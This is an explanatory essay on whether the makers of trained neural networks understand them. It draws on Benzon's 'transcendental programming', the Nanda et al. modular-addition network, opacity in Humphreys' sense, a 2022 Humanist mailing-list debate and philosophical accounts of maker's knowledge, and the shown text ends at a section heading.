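# Transcendent and non-transcendent programming: do the makers of learned systems understand them?

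## Programs that are written and systems that are trained

A computer program is a set of instructions that a machine carries out. For most of the history of computing, people wrote those instructions themselves, line by line. A second method has spread since the 2010s. Engineers build a system with a great many adjustable numbers, give it examples of a task, and run an automatic procedure that changes the numbers until the system does the task well. Speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT depend on these systems, most of which are neural networks, named for their loose resemblance to nerve cells. The adjustable numbers in a network are called weights, and adjusting them is called training.

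Someone who writes a program has a reason for each part of it, while someone who trains a network gets a working system whose internal numbers no person chose. Some hold that the makers of learned systems do not understand them. Others answer that makers do understand them because they built them, that nobody ever fully understood hand-written programs either, or that makers understand a learned system at some levels of description but not at others. Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions: whether anyone can recover the procedure inside a trained network, and how far makers can foresee and direct what they train.

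Transcendent programming is the older method of writing a program from outside it, with all its parts in view and a purpose for each. Non-transcendent programming means producing a system by training, without anyone specifying its inner workings. Neither phrase is standard in computer science or philosophy. Both adapt a word used in 2014 by William Benzon, an American literary scholar who also writes about minds and computers.

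### Benzon's distinction

Benzon came to the subject from poetry. In *The Story of My Intellectual Life*, he recalls that he set out in the early 1970s to find the mechanisms behind Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" and still had not found them some forty years later. He distinguished two ways of making a machine in a 2014 blog post, *What's it mean, minds are built from the inside?* Shortly before, he had argued that "superintelligent" computers lie somewhere between very unlikely and impossible, partly because such a machine would have to build up its knowledge "from the inside", since nobody was going to program it in. In the new post he tried to explain what "from the inside" meant.

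He starts with the ordinary programmer, who in his account works through a series of steps. The programmer surveys the application domain, the part of the world the program will deal with, and builds a conceptual model of it. The programmer then expresses the model in a design formalism, formulates processes in that formalism, and writes code to implement them. This also takes some knowledge of the computer, because the machine's operations determine the language of the code.

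To write a payroll program, for example, a programmer first finds out how the firm pays people and what tax law requires. The programmer then chooses concepts such as gross pay and deduction, works out how they relate, sets them out in tables and diagrams, and translates these into code. If a payslip is wrong, the programmer can trace the figure back through the code to the concept behind it.

Benzon calls this a "transcendental" relationship with the computer and the application domain. The programmer stands outside and "above" both and commands them "from on high". This use of the word is Benzon's own, as are the quotation marks around it, and he does not present it as an established term. He uses it to describe where the programmer stands, not in Kant's sense. Kant used "transcendental" for the inquiry into the conditions that make experience possible, and "transcendent" for what lies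 beyond all possible experience.

He also concedes that the transcendence is "all too frequently" flawed because the programmer knows the domain or the computer badly, and that poor software results. His distinction therefore concerns the position from which someone makes a program, which doesn't guarantee good understanding. A programmer who misreads the tax law has still written each line on purpose, and a colleague can in principle find the mistaken line. But the concession is a large one, because if programmers' understanding is poor often enough, the difference between a hand-written program and a learned system shrinks.

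Benzon thinks that with neural networks the programmer loses the transcendent position itself, and "no longer has transcendental knowledge of the inner operations of the program". His examples are networks that recognise speech sounds or faces. The makers supply a front end that turns sound or light into numbers. The computer then runs a learning routine that produces a set of weights, which determine how it classifies each new input. Anyone can look at the weights, but for the most part they will be "opaque to human inspection", with no obvious relationship to the program's inputs and outputs.

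The maker of a trained system loses less than the imagery of height suggests. The maker of a face recogniser still knows how the computer works and decides what the system is for, but no longer knows the program's inner operations. Nor does the maker need a model of the domain, because nobody has to work out what distinguishes one face from another before training begins. Benzon also hedges his claim with "for the most part" and "in detail", and he speaks of no *obvious* relationship, which leaves room for one that patient work might reveal. He offers no experiment, only an analogy with people, who do not know in detail what goes on in one another's minds either.

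Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Benzon and Rovira (2022) disagreed about it on the mailing list Humanist, in an exchange titled *death of the author 2.0 continued, or the opaque & the different*. Benzon pasted the passage from 2014 into his answer and added that such things did not exist twenty years earlier. That is true of chatbots like ChatGPT, but trained neural networks are decades older.

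### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent an image, a sound or a piece of text, and puts out numbers that represent an answer. The calculation runs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum on, usually after a small fixed operation such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can do entirely different things, such as recognising faces or producing noise.

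Training begins with random weights, so the network's first answers are useless. The makers supply examples, each of which, in the simplest case, pairs an input with the correct output. They also supply a formula for the error, or loss, which is larger the further the network's output is from the correct one. A training program runs the examples through the network, computes the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce it, and adjusts each weight a little in that direction. The program repeats this process, called gradient descent, often many thousands of times.

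A network with a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic of training. Suppose its output is the weight times the input. The makers want it to triple numbers, but they supply only one example, with input 2 and correct output 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, which misses by 4. The error, measured as the square of the miss, is 16. Calculus shows that at this point the error falls at a rate of 16 for each unit by which the weight rises. The makers have set the step size, called the learning rate, at 0.05, so the weight rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring the weight as close to 3 as anyone likes, although nobody entered that number.

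The finished weight in this toy case is easy to read, so training alone does not make a system opaque. A large network is harder to understand because it has billions of weights, each weight contributes to many different answers, and each adjustment during training depends on the values of the other weights at that moment. The whole course of training produces each weight's final value, but no person had a reason for that value.

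The makers still choose the architecture (the number and kind of layers and the connections between them), the data, the objective, and the training procedure, including the size of the steps and when to stop. The objective is what the network is scored on during training. For a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the objective in the first stage of training is to predict the next piece of a text. The makers do not choose the values of the weights. Even the random starting values come from a generator, and two runs that differ only in those values will finish with different weights.

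Learned systems still involve transcendent programming. People can write by hand both the program that trains a network and the program that runs the finished network, and every line of that code can have a purpose. Only the product of training has parts that nobody specified. Benzon allows for this when he says that we can design a machine to learn and give it an environment to learn in, while what it learns takes shape outside our purview.

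OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The claim about behaviours does not follow from the fact that nobody chose the weights, because makers select data and objectives to get some behaviours and avoid others. Experiments are needed to find out how well they succeed.

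### One task in both forms

Modular addition illustrates the comparison well, because people have both written programs to do it and trained systems to do it. It is the arithmetic of clocks. On a twelve-hour clock, nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Addition modulo 113 works the same way, with 113 in place of twelve. One adds two numbers between 0 and 112, then subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37.

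A hand-written program for addition modulo 113 takes one line, (a + b) mod 113. All of Benzon's steps appear in it. The domain is the whole numbers from 0 to 112, the model is the idea of a remainder, the formalism is ordinary arithmetic notation, and the code is nearly identical to the notation. A schoolchild can learn what each symbol does.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a network to do the same task. They used a small transformer, the type of architecture that also underlies today's large language models. Its input has the form "a b =", and it outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest score is the network's answer. The encoding treats each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to mark 50 as larger than 49 or next to it, so the network starts with no information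 about the order of the numbers. The team trained it on fewer than a third of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

| What the makers chose | The choice for the main network |
|---|---|
| Architecture | One layer; 128 numbers to represent each symbol; 4 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position in the input to another; 512 hidden units |
| Data | 30 per cent of all pairs, about 3,830, with their correct answers |
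| Objective | A high score for the correct answer and low scores for the other 112 |
| Training procedure | Gradient descent in a common variant named AdamW, on all training pairs at once; learning rate 0.001; a steady pull of all weights towards zero ("weight decay"); 40,000 passes |

The sizes in the table multiply out to about 225,000 weights, but the table does not give the value of any of them, or the rule for modular addition. The makers knew the rule and used it to mark the answers, but they put it into the network only through examples.

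The network soon answered the training pairs without error but still failed on most of the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the training pairs. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the roughly 8,900 pairs outside the training set rose to nearly 100 per cent. From then on it did the same job as the one-line program, answering 37 for 100 and 50, for example. The program follows a rule that somebody wrote, whereas the network computes its answers from 225,000 decimals that nobody wrote. Nanda and colleagues went on to investigate what procedure those decimals carry out.

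In this example, the makers know the right answer for every possible input and can check all 12,769 cases in a moment. These advantages are unusual. People normally turn to training when they have no rule to write down. No one has a one-line program for telling faces apart or holding a conversation, and no one can list every input such a system will meet.

### Three tests of understanding

In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, the computer scientist Tomas Petricek (2020) compares written programs and trained systems by looking at what people do with them. The approach comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept means no more than the operations people carry out with it. Execution is much the same for both, a long series of instructions that turns an input into an output. Construction clearly differs, because people write the logic of a written program but adapt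 a trained system's numerical parameters to sample data.

Programmers can prove that an ordinary program meets its specification, though this may take great labour. For a deep network, they can verify that the weights propagate correctly, but little about what the program does. To understand an ordinary program, they can study its code or ask the people who wrote it. Even where no single person grasps the whole, somebody once knew why each line was there. To explain one weight in a network, they would have to retrace the entire learning process. Petricek adds that this depends on the type of learning. People can follow how a decision tree, a learned chain of yes-or-no questions, reaches its result.

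"Understanding" in this list is still a loose word, and people who argue about learned systems often use it to mean different abilities. Three are worth distinguishing: explaining how a particular output comes about, predicting what the system will do in cases nobody has run yet, and changing its behaviour as intended without changing anything else.

The one-line program's author can explain the 37, predict the answer for any pair, and turn the program into addition modulo 97 by editing one number. In other cases, a person may be able to explain, predict or change something without being able to do all three. Someone who has lived in a building for years can predict what the lift will do without knowing how its control circuit works. A seismologist can explain an earthquake afterwards but could not have predicted its date and can do nothing to change it. A doctor may reliably relieve pain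 with a drug whose action nobody can explain.

The newly trained network gives a mixed result. Its makers can predict nearly all its answers, but they do this from their knowledge of the task, without looking at the weights. They can change it to modulo 97 by training it afresh on new examples, but they could not say which of the 225,000 numbers to edit. If asked why it answered 37, they could list the several hundred thousand multiplications and additions that produced the answer, but most people would feel that this did not explain it.

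The philosopher Henk de Regt has made the idea of foresight more exact. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and contains no contradiction. His criterion for intelligibility dates from a 2017 book, and *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates it: scientists find a theory intelligible, in a given context, if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". For example, a physicist who can see, before working out any figures, that a gas in a closed vessel will press harder on the walls when it gets hotter finds the theory of gases intelligible.

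The idea has a history in physics. Werner Heisenberg wrote in 1927, in a passage that *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) takes from de Regt's book, that we believe we understand a theory when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that its application never leads to contradictions. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts this criterion because it allows an experimental test of whether scientists have understood a new idea, based on what they can do with it, without inspecting their methods. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) connects the criterion with the ability to manipulate a model and to predict how the thing it represents would behave in circumstances that have not occurred. This brings de Regt's criterion close to the tests of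 foreseeing and changing.

The criterion was designed for theories, so it needs some adjustment for neural networks. De Jong and De Haro (2025) apply it to artefacts in *Technological Understanding*. An artefact is intelligible to a person in a given context, they propose, if that person can recognise the characteristic consequences of its operations "without practically performing these operations". In their example, an experienced radiologist can tell, without running the scan, how a change in an MRI scanner's magnetic field or radio pulses will alter the image. Their account deals mainly with physical devices, though they expect it could extend to software with suitable changes.

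The one-line program passes easily. Anyone who reads it can see that the order of the two numbers makes no difference, that the answer never exceeds 112, and that raising either number by 1 raises the answer by 1, or returns it to 0 if it was 112. The trained network's makers would predict the same three things about the network, and they would nearly always be right, but they would be inferring them from the task, not from the network itself. If the network failed on some odd group of pairs, they could not foresee it from knowing the task or from looking at the raw weights.

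De Regt offers the criterion as sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and it suits quantitative theories best, so a maker who fails it may still understand the system in some other way. De Jong and De Haro report that the philosopher Mieke Boon prefers a broader notion, on which a theory is intelligible to people who can reason with it to solve the problems that concern them. Intelligibility also depends on the person and the context. A scanner that is intelligible to a radiologist is a black box to most patients. Similarly, the claim that "the makers" understand a network doesn't specify which makers, or what training and tools they have.

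The test of changing matters especially to engineers. De Regt and colleagues note that a good explanation of why a device failed should contain information that helps to redesign it. De Jong and De Haro go further, holding that a designer must know enough about how a phenomenon is caused to produce, control and manipulate it. Training makes this claim somewhat harder to defend. Nanda and colleagues were able to train a network to add correctly without first knowing how its weights would do so. They did know a different kind of cause, namely that a network of this shape, adjusted in this way on these examples, tends to end up adding correctly. Much of the dispute is about whether that kind of knowledge is enough to count as understanding the system.

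## The view that makers of learned systems do not understand them

Benzon's remark that the programmer of a neural network no longer knows its inner operations is the conclusion of an argument, although he did not set the argument out in steps. In full it runs like this:

1. A maker understands the inner workings of a thing either by having specified them or by being able to read them.
2. Nobody specified the weights of a learned system.
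3. Nobody can read the weights as programmers read code.
4. The makers of a learned system therefore do not understand its inner workings.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is weaker than the slogan "nobody understands these systems". Even if it is true, the makers of the network for addition modulo 113 might still be able to predict its answers, though they could not explain, from what happens inside the network, why it answered 37 for 100 and 50.

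Nobody specified the weights, because training sets them. Makers may still specify the workings indirectly when they choose the data and the objective, and the view that makers know what they built starts from that possibility.

The opening premise is more doubtful, because people understand many things that they did not specify and cannot read. William Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood by tying off vessels and estimating how much blood the heart moves. Since experiments are another way to understand inner workings, the argument needs the further premise that nobody has yet experimented on learned systems successfully enough to understand them. The conclusion then holds only for a given time and a given system.

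### Turing on the ignorant teacher

The idea is much older than ChatGPT. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced his imitation game, Turing (1950) asked how anyone could program a machine to pass for a human being in written conversation. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to discard any work. He wanted a faster method, and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

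Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where one wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, but he conceded that people get such a picture only with a struggle. Benzon drew a similar contrast in 2014, with a similar concession. Turing also thought that most of the programs one could put into a machine would make it do things that nobody could make sense of.

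Earlier in the paper, Turing had allowed engineers to enter a machine in the imitation game even if they could not satisfactorily describe how it worked, because their method was largely experimental. He therefore assumed that people can build a working machine without being able to explain it. He had almost no learning machines to observe, so his remarks are a hedged forecast. He also expected an experimenter who traced the cause of a weakness in a child-machine to be able to think of a cure, which requires some knowledge of the machine's inner workings.

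### Why nobody can read the weights as code

A payroll program might contain the line `net_pay = gross_pay - income_tax(gross_pay) - pension`. Someone new to the program can tell from the names what each quantity stands for. `income_tax` refers to a separate module that only calculates the tax, so a programmer knows where to look when the law changes. The line may also have a comment, which the computer ignores, explaining why the pension is deducted after tax.

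The computer doesn't need any of this. It would run `a = b - f(b) - c` just as well, but a programmer who had only that version would find the program harder to understand. The program would still be divided into parts, though, so the programmer could feed numbers into `f`, notice that the results match the tax tables, and restore the function's name.

A trained network has no names to restore, and nobody divided up its work. The makers lay out layers and attention heads but don't assign them jobs. Gradient descent only lowers the error, and a network gets no better score for keeping its tax calculation in one place. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the way these models learn and operate is not optimised in the slightest for human readers. He also reports that when his colleagues looked at single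 units, or neurons, in language models, they found a few that stood for one recognisable word or idea, while the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of many.

Researchers call a recognisable thing that a network keeps track of, such as a wheel in a picture or a hesitant tone in a text, a feature. When a network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature a combination of units, they call the arrangement superposition. A made-up case with four units and six features shows how it works. Each feature switches on two units:

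| Feature | Units that switch on |
|---|---|
| cat | 1 and 2 |
| Tuesday | 1 and 3 |
| France | 1 and 4 |
| rain | 2 and 3 |
| debt | 2 and 4 |
| violin | 3 and 4 |

Each feature uses two units, and each unit serves three features. Someone who watches unit 1 alone sees it switch on for cats, Tuesdays and France and cannot tell what it represents. The scheme works well when only one feature is present at a time. If all four units are on, the input may contain a cat and a violin, or a Tuesday and a debt, or France and rain. Networks can tolerate this ambiguity if most features are absent from most inputs, and sharing units lets them represent more features than they have units.

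In a real network the units take graded values, there may be many thousands of them, and nobody has the table. Researchers must work out which features exist and which combinations stand for them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. They add that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people, so some rows of the table might have no word in the left-hand column.

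All this supports the premise that nobody can read weights the way programmers read code. People might still be able to decipher the weights, since superposition is a kind of cipher and people have broken ciphers before.

### Humphreys on opacity

Benzon called the weights "opaque", a word the philosopher Paul Humphreys had defined when writing about computer simulations, programs that calculate step by step how something such as the climate develops. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) quotes his 2009 definition, by which a process is "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" exactly when X does not know, at that time, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Humphreys also defined a stronger kind, in which a process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X exactly when X, given its nature, cannot know all of these elements.

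Plain opacity depends on the person and the time. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that a process may be opaque to someone today and transparent to the same person later, and that two people may know different amounts about it at the same moment. A network can therefore be opaque to the engineers who trained it and less opaque to a colleague who has spent a year analyzing it. Essential opacity depends only on what the person is capable of, so no amount of study removes it.

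San Pedro reads Humphreys as holding that computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings. Humphreys' reason was that most simulations involve so many computations, at such speed, that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. That reason does not depend on training, so on Humphreys' definition a hand-written program can be as opaque when it runs as a learned one. Beisbart's running example is HadCM3, a British Met Office climate model whose code people wrote. The definition alone therefore does not capture the loss that Benzon had in mind.

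The small network for modular addition shows that the two difficulties are separate. A person checking one step every ten seconds, eight hours a day, could get through all of its several hundred thousand multiplications and additions within a year and still have no idea why they amount to addition.

Whether the network would still be opaque to this patient person depends on what counts as an "epistemically relevant element", and Beisbart objects that Humphreys never made this clear. If the elements are large, there are few of them and a scientist can know them, but if they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Neural networks pose a slightly different difficulty, because nobody knows in advance what their large elements are. A climate scientist can point to the part of the program that deals with sea ice, but the makers of a network have only the multiplications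 until somebody discovers how they group together.

Beisbart proposes calling a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition fits learned systems better because it makes opacity a matter of degree and takes account of understanding, which the person who has checked a year's worth of sums still lacks.

*On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on the academic-run blog Crooked Timber, applies Humphreys' idea to large language models. It claims that neither users nor engineers can currently survey, in real time, the steps that lead to an output. It leaves aside whether physical reality or the cost of such surveillance prevents this. The real-time standard is demanding. An engineer who needed a week to reconstruct the reasons for an answer would not meet it, though most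 people would say that this engineer understood the answer.

### Grown, not built

In the opening paper of a recent series, *The Strange Science*, Ayonrinde, of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Jaburi write that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". They explain that researchers typically don't know how a network does its task because no human wrote a blueprint for how it should do it. Amodei credits Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, with saying that such systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei writes that a video game character in ordinary software speaks a line because a person programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, its makers have no idea, "at a specific or precise level", why it produced one word rather than another.

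Amodei compares making a model to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species, supplies water and light, and puts up a trellis. These choices decide roughly where the plant grows, but the gardener cannot foresee its exact shape and finds it hard to explain afterwards. The makers of a model likewise set the conditions of training, and the mechanisms emerge from these. He says people also understand economies and snowflakes in principle but not in detail.

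Unlike a botanist, who cannot measure every molecule in a plant, a researcher can read every weight in a network, repeat any run exactly and change any number at will. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build their paper around this difference. They find it strange that complete knowledge of the parts brings little understanding of the whole. They conclude that people have to study networks as they study nature, by observation, conjecture and refutation, even though networks are artificial and purely mathematical.

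Amodei's testimony deserves some weight because he runs a company that makes these models, and few companies like to admit that they don't know how their product works. But he also had a reason to stress this ignorance, since his essay argues for more interpretability research, which Anthropic was investing in and hoped would give it a commercial advantage. He probably exaggerates when he calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane and his colleagues showed in the 1970s how it relieves pain.

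### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that learned systems are opaque may mean that nobody designed their workings, that nobody understands them now, or that nobody ever could. People easily move from one of these claims to the next as though each followed from the one before.

The view that makers of learned systems do not understand them can mean that nobody designed the systems' workings, that nobody understands those workings now, or that nobody ever will. These claims do not imply one another. Nobody designed the heart, yet physiologists understand it well, and a firm may run an old payroll program that somebody designed with care but no current employee understands. The claims also need different evidence. A description of training is enough to show that nobody designed a network's workings. Showing that nobody understands them now requires checking what researchers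 have found out about that network, and a single success can overturn the claim for it. Only an argument about the limits of human minds, or about the networks themselves, could show that nobody will ever understand them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer ideas that could support such an argument, though they hope it fails. They connect understanding with compression. Understanding a set of observations partly means having a shorter account from which one could reproduce them. If the observations have no regularity, there is no shorter account and nothing to understand. A network that had only memorised random answers would be an example, because the only full explanation of its behaviour would be the list of answers.

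The network for modular addition may have come close to that state early on, before it could answer pairs from outside its training set. Memorised answers would not have covered those pairs, so by the end of training the network's weights must have contained some regularity. But a regularity may be too intricate or too alien for people to grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also assume that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture, and they think mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless without it.

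Amodei is bolder, writing in 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. As in medicine, reliable diagnosis doesn't require full understanding, so even if he is right, much of what goes on inside the models may remain unexplained.

| | Nobody designed the workings | Nobody understands them now | Nobody could understand them |
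|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Implied, for what the machine learns | The teacher is often "very largely" ignorant | No claim |
| Benzon | Yes | Yes, for the most part | Expects lasting ignorance of the detail, but gives no argument that it must last |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Yes | Researchers typically do not | No, as a conjecture |
| Amodei | Yes, beyond the general conditions | Yes, at a precise level | No |

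Benzon's position is the hardest to classify. In 2014 he wrote that we are not going to know in detail how a learning computer does what it does, which seems to be a prediction as well as a description of the present. By the end of 2022 he was also writing that people had begun to work out how the models operate.

### Rovira's objections and Benzon's answers

Benzon's fullest defence of his view came in December 2022 on the Humanist mailing list, where the literary scholar James Rovira repeatedly objected to it. Most issues of the list combine messages from several people. In Smithers, Benzon and McCarty (2022), *death of the author 2.0 continued*, Benzon explained why he had called ChatGPT a "being". He said he wanted a neutral word because programmers hadn't composed ChatGPT by assembling code, as they do other programs, and nobody had a good category for it yet.

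He gave his reasons the next day, in Rovira, Benzon and colleagues (2022), *death of the author 2.0*. Nobody wrote ChatGPT line by line, because another program compiled the language model at its core from a huge body of text. "The resulting model is opaque to us, we didn't program it," he wrote, and he called ChatGPT something fundamentally new in the universe. He compared it to a sheepdog, which rounds up the sheep on the herder's order. Neither the order nor the dog's training would have achieved anything without capacities the dog already had.

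In *death of the author 2.0 continued, or swinging on a star* (Rovira and Friedman, 2022), Rovira asked how a thing could be both completely new and opaque, and how anyone could make claims about it before knowing what it is. He wondered whether Benzon was confusing what a thing is (ontology) with what it does (functionality).

In his exchange with Rovira, Benzon replied by restating the contrast with source code, which people can examine to see how a program operates. They can look at ChatGPT's model too, he wrote, but "it won't mean anything to you". This explains what he meant by opaque but doesn't show that something opaque can also be new. He could have answered that newness and opacity concern different aspects of ChatGPT. Anyone can see that no earlier program conversed so well, and learn that its makers trained it, without knowing what procedure the training produced.

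Rovira's question weakens one part of Benzon's claim, that ChatGPT operates on principles and mechanisms unlike those of any other kind of program. If nobody can tell what the mechanisms are, there is no basis for saying that they are unlike all others. A network trained to add, for example, might turn out to use a method that a mathematician would recognise.

The day after Benzon's reply, Rovira argued that the mind of a monkey or a dog is just as opaque as a human mind, yet nobody concludes that monkeys, dogs and humans are the same sort of thing. He borrowed an image from the philosopher Jacobi, of a sock with an elaborate knitted pattern. If someone pulls on the loose end for long enough, all that remains is a length of yarn. Rovira saw ChatGPT as a new pattern in the old yarn, a new kind of function but not a new kind of being.

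Benzon answered in *death of the author 2.0 continued* (Benzon, Smithers and Friedman, 2022). He wrote that people recognise their kinship with monkeys and dogs, but that those animals lack language, whereas ChatGPT has it in some non-trivial way. The sock, he wrote, was made of "a very different kind" of yarn. He illustrated this with a manga by Osamu Tezuka in which an artificial person made of artificial cells appears alongside ordinary robots.

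Rovira was not satisfied, and in Rovira and McCarty (2022), under the same title, he explained that by "yarn" he meant what the device is physically made of, and that everything else is function and output. He added that we can know what cells are made of before we know how they work. He also asked how Benzon could attribute intention to a black box without seeing into it.

Rovira is plainly right about yarn in this sense, since ChatGPT runs on computer chips like any other program. Benzon has a case only if "yarn" means what the program itself consists of, which is weights instead of written instructions. But the argument that makers do not understand learned systems doesn't depend on either reading, or on whether ChatGPT is a new kind of being. Rovira's remark about cells describes the makers' predicament rather well, because they know what the network is made of but not how it works.

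The point about animals does not refute the argument either. An earlier Crooked Timber post, from March 2026, accepts that human minds are often opaque, in Humphreys' sense, to each other and even to themselves. Opacity therefore does not show that something is new. But nobody made the monkey's mind, so nobody expected its maker to understand it, whereas people do expect programmers to understand their programs. Benzon's observation about language is a reason to find ChatGPT interesting, but it has no bearing on whether ChatGPT's makers understand it.

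Tim Smithers, who had built AI software, disputed the premises. Writing in the same issue as Benzon's reply about yarn, he held that machine learning is a kind of programming, "programming with data", and that whether code is transparent depends on what its reader knows. He argued that others might follow ChatGPT's code even if it meant nothing to Benzon, and that people who knew this kind of programming had been able to understand the code of OpenAI's earlier models.

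Benzon replied that Smithers was looking at the wrong object (Rovira and Benzon 2022). He distinguished the engine, whose code people wrote and can read, from the model that the engine produces. The model is an arrangement of numbers, and even the people at OpenAI who coded the engine cannot look at a set of those numbers and connect it with what ChatGPT writes. He compared the numbers to DNA, most of which biologists cannot match to features of the animal or plant. Henry Schaffer (2022), another member of the list, supported him. He observed that source code has comments but a neural network has none about what it does, and that reading the code that pushes data through the network does little to help anyone understand the output.

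This distinction shows why a better programmer could not simply read the system. In his last message, Smithers (2022) shifted his argument to the weights. He did not know whether OpenAI could relate them to ChatGPT's output, but he had seen people do it for very large systems of this kind. He said it took hard work, ingenuity, teamwork and powerful purpose-built tools, as the study of any complicated software does. He thought ChatGPT's scale made the job harder but not impossible.

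Smithers rejected the claim that nobody could understand such systems. Benzon's DNA analogy doesn't support it either, since biologists keep discovering what stretches of supposed junk DNA do. Benzon had said as much himself, and had written that the work of figuring out the models "has only just begun". By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how far that work had got. Smithers did not name the systems he had seen people decipher, or say how much of their behaviour the weights explained.

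## The view that makers understand what they built

Benzon and Smithers argued about what people could learn by inspecting ChatGPT's weights, but makers can sometimes know about what they made without inspecting it. A carpenter who has just built a bookcase knows how many shelves it has without counting them. Philosophers call this maker's knowledge, the knowledge someone has of a thing because they made it. If the engineers who build learned systems have it, they may understand those systems without being able to read the weights. But engineers make the training process, which then produces the weights.

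### What making something teaches its maker

The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico gave the idea its best-known form in *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians* (1710). He held that the true and the made are interchangeable, so people fully know only what they have assembled from its elements. In his view, God knows nature because he made it, and people know mathematics because they make its points and numbers. People know nature only so far as they can produce similar effects by experiment. By this standard, engineers know the training program and the architecture, which they assembled piece by piece, but not the weights, which they did not assemble. Vico's allowance for experiment helps their case a little, because they can produce another such network, but people can reproduce something without knowing how it works, as a cook can bake another loaf without knowing why dough rises.

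In the *New Science*, his later book on history, Vico argued that people can understand laws and customs because people made them. He also held that these institutions often turned out differently from what anyone had intended. So he thought people could come to understand something they had made without planning it.

Thomas Hobbes had made a similar claim in 1656, in a work addressed to the professors of mathematics at Oxford. He wrote that geometry allows proof because we draw its lines and figures ourselves. For example, someone who knows that a circle comes from turning a line about one fixed end knows, without measuring, that every point on it is equally far from the centre. He said the same of political philosophy, because we make the commonwealth ourselves. But we do not know how natural bodies were constructed, so we have to reason back from their effects and can prove only what their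 causes may be.

Hobbes's view is the most favorable to engineers, because they know how the weights came about. They wrote the procedure that generates the weights and can repeat every step. But a circle's equal radii follow from the rule for drawing it in one easy inference, whereas a network's inner procedure follows from its training only through thousands of rounds of arithmetic on hundreds of thousands of numbers. Nanda and colleagues found out how their network adds by investigating it after training rather than by deduction, much as Hobbes thought we must investigate natural bodies.

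Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) deals with actions more than products. People usually know what they are doing on purpose without watching themselves do it. She contrasts a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has recorded something wrongly, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what the shopper did. She also observes that someone can know what they are doing under one description and not under another. For example, a man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's.

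An engineer therefore knows, in Anscombe's sense, that they are training a network to add, but not that they are also giving one of its weights the value −0.31. If the network gets its sums wrong, the fault lies in the training, not in the engineer's idea of what the network is for. On Anscombe's account, makers have secure knowledge of what they meant to do, but this doesn't extend to anything inside the network that they did not intend.

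Luciano Floridi's *What a Maker's Knowledge Could Be* (2018) tries to define this kind of knowledge more exactly. Alice knows that Bob's coffee is sweet because she put two spoonfuls of sugar in it. She could not have worked this out by logic alone, since the coffee might have been bitter, but she doesn't need to taste it either. If Bob tells her that it is sweet, he gives her no information, which Floridi treats as a mark of maker's knowledge.

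His example suggests a test for whether makers understand a learned system: would a report about the system be news to them? Nanda and colleagues already knew that their network had four attention heads, but the value of any weight would have been news to them, and so would the method by which the network added. Alice's case is easy because sugar has a simple effect on coffee. If she had stirred yeast into sweetened fruit juice and left it for a month, she would have known exactly what she put in, but she might still have had to taste it to know what she had made.

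Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made the same distinction when someone asked whether ChatGPT had surprised him, given that he had built it. He answered that he and his colleagues had not built the thing, and that "what we build is a process which builds the thing". VentureBeat reported that he then compared the process to alchemy and called the result so mysterious that one could study it for years.

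### The case from known mechanism

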